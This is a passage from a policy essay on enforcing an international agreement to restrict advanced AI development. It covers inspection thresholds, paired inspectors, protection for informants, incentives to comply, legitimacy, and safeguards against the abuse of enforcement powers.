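Gradual tightening works better for rules that bind many small actors than for rules that bind a few large companies, so members of an agreement could put the largest data centres under inspection immediately and lower the size threshold later. Scher and colleagues describe such a schedule, starting with sites of more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and moving to sites of more than 10,000 over the next thirty. They acknowledge that this would give owners of smaller groups of chips more time to hide them.

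Joint drafting could make the rules more acceptable to the states that have to enforce them, much as borrowed laws seem to work better in countries that adapt them. Under the MIRI draft, other countries would join an agreement run by the United States and China, at least at first. A larger council would give them more reason to regard the rules as their own, but it would decide more slowly and probably agree on weaker limits. A reasonable compromise would be to let all members vote on the permanent rules and let a small group handle emergencies.

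Taiwan complicates an international agreement because it produces most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear sites as a precedent. International inspectors visit them under an arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Inspectors, informants and rewards

Local inspectors speak the language, know which companies are real and can call on the police. They are also easier to bribe or pressure, and a government that prefers mock compliance will choose them accordingly. Argentina and Brazil found a good solution for their nuclear plants in 1991. Under their joint agency, Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, alongside the international inspectors. For AI, pairing a local inspector with one from a rival country would combine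 local knowledge with a strong motive to find cheating, though the rival would also have a strong motive to steal secrets.

Informants would be particularly important for the research ban because there would be so little other evidence of violations. They would need protection from secrecy laws as well as from their employers. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that his country had secretly developed Novichok agents. Russia jailed him and tried him for disclosing state secrets. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention while the case was open, but did not drop the case until 1994. An AI agreement could require members to legalize confidential reports to the treaty body and to let informants leave the country. Governments would resist, because an engineer who reports a forbidden project may also reveal military secrets. Informants would have little reason to trust a promise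 of protection from a state that is running the project itself.

A clause that rewards compliance may be the most effective one. Under the MIRI draft, members could normally buy AI chips and non-members could not. This rule has the same effect as the threat of exclusion in the compliance condition, and it does not require a foreign court. The Montreal Protocol's fund likewise helped persuade China and India to join, though it could not stop private factories from making CFC-11 later.

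A member might build up its chip industry and then leave the agreement, so the draft allows sales of chip-making machines only with the council's consensus. Giving chips to a government also does not compensate a laboratory that has to give up its most valuable work. Paying companies and researchers for their losses would be expensive, but it would give them less reason to obstruct the agreement.

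### Would shared danger make the rules more legitimate?

Supporters can reply that this is too pessimistic, because an AI agreement would protect the people it restrains. A refinery worker in China gains nothing from American sanctions on Iran, but a Chinese engineer would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. People who believed this would need fewer threats to comply. They might report a secret training run out of fear, as people report a neighbour who stores explosives.

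Belief in the danger is common among experts but far from universal. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Even a researcher who shares the fear may think that her own project is the safe one, or that someone worse will build the same thing if she doesn't. Elon Musk has given a version of the second reason for taking part in the race.

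People may also accept that the danger is real and still object to who makes the rules. An engineer in Lagos or Paris might want strict limits but resent having the United States and China set them. And if the agreement worked, no catastrophe would occur, so the limits would look less necessary to people each year.

Shared danger therefore gives an AI agreement a better claim to legitimacy than most sanctions have, but only where people believe in the danger and trust the institution. Visible incidents would probably persuade more people of the danger than official warnings would. The planned US–China incident channel could help if the two governments published some of what they learned.

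### The danger of strong enforcement

A system strong enough to find a secret AI project could also be a powerful tool of oppression. The MIRI draft would gather chips in monitored places, track researchers and possibly let the council switch off chips remotely. A government could use the research ban to silence a scientist it disliked, or use inspections to cripple a company that hosted its critics.

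Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. If superintelligence is far off or impossible, the agreement would create new powers to prevent something that would not happen soon, if ever. Nobody can know in advance which is the case, so the powers need limits.

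One provision in the draft is especially open to abuse. Under it, AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This assumption is a sensible reason to send inspectors, but if a national court applied it in a criminal trial, a student who miscounted her chips and accidentally exceeded the limits could be punished for endangering humanity. An agreement should confine the assumption to inspections and require prosecutors to prove intent for any serious offence.

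Inspections can also serve as cover for spying. In 1999 American officials told *The New York Times* that US spies had worked undercover on the UN teams that searched Iraq for banned weapons. The news supported Iraq's complaints about the inspectors and made it harder for later inspectors to claim neutrality. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would share information about declared training runs with the United States and China so that each could check on the other, but each would also learn what the other's companies were doing. Inspectors could instead report only whether a site had complied, and release details only when they found a breach.

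Courts or an independent panel should be able to review orders against individuals, and switching off chips should require more than one government's approval. The research ban should expire unless members renew it. These limits would all slow enforcement, and a secret project might exploit the delay. The delay would matter little for registered data centres, because inspectors would already be on site. It would matter more for an unregistered data centre that could finish a forbidden training run in nine hours, so members would have to let inspectors cut its power first, with the owner free to appeal afterwards.
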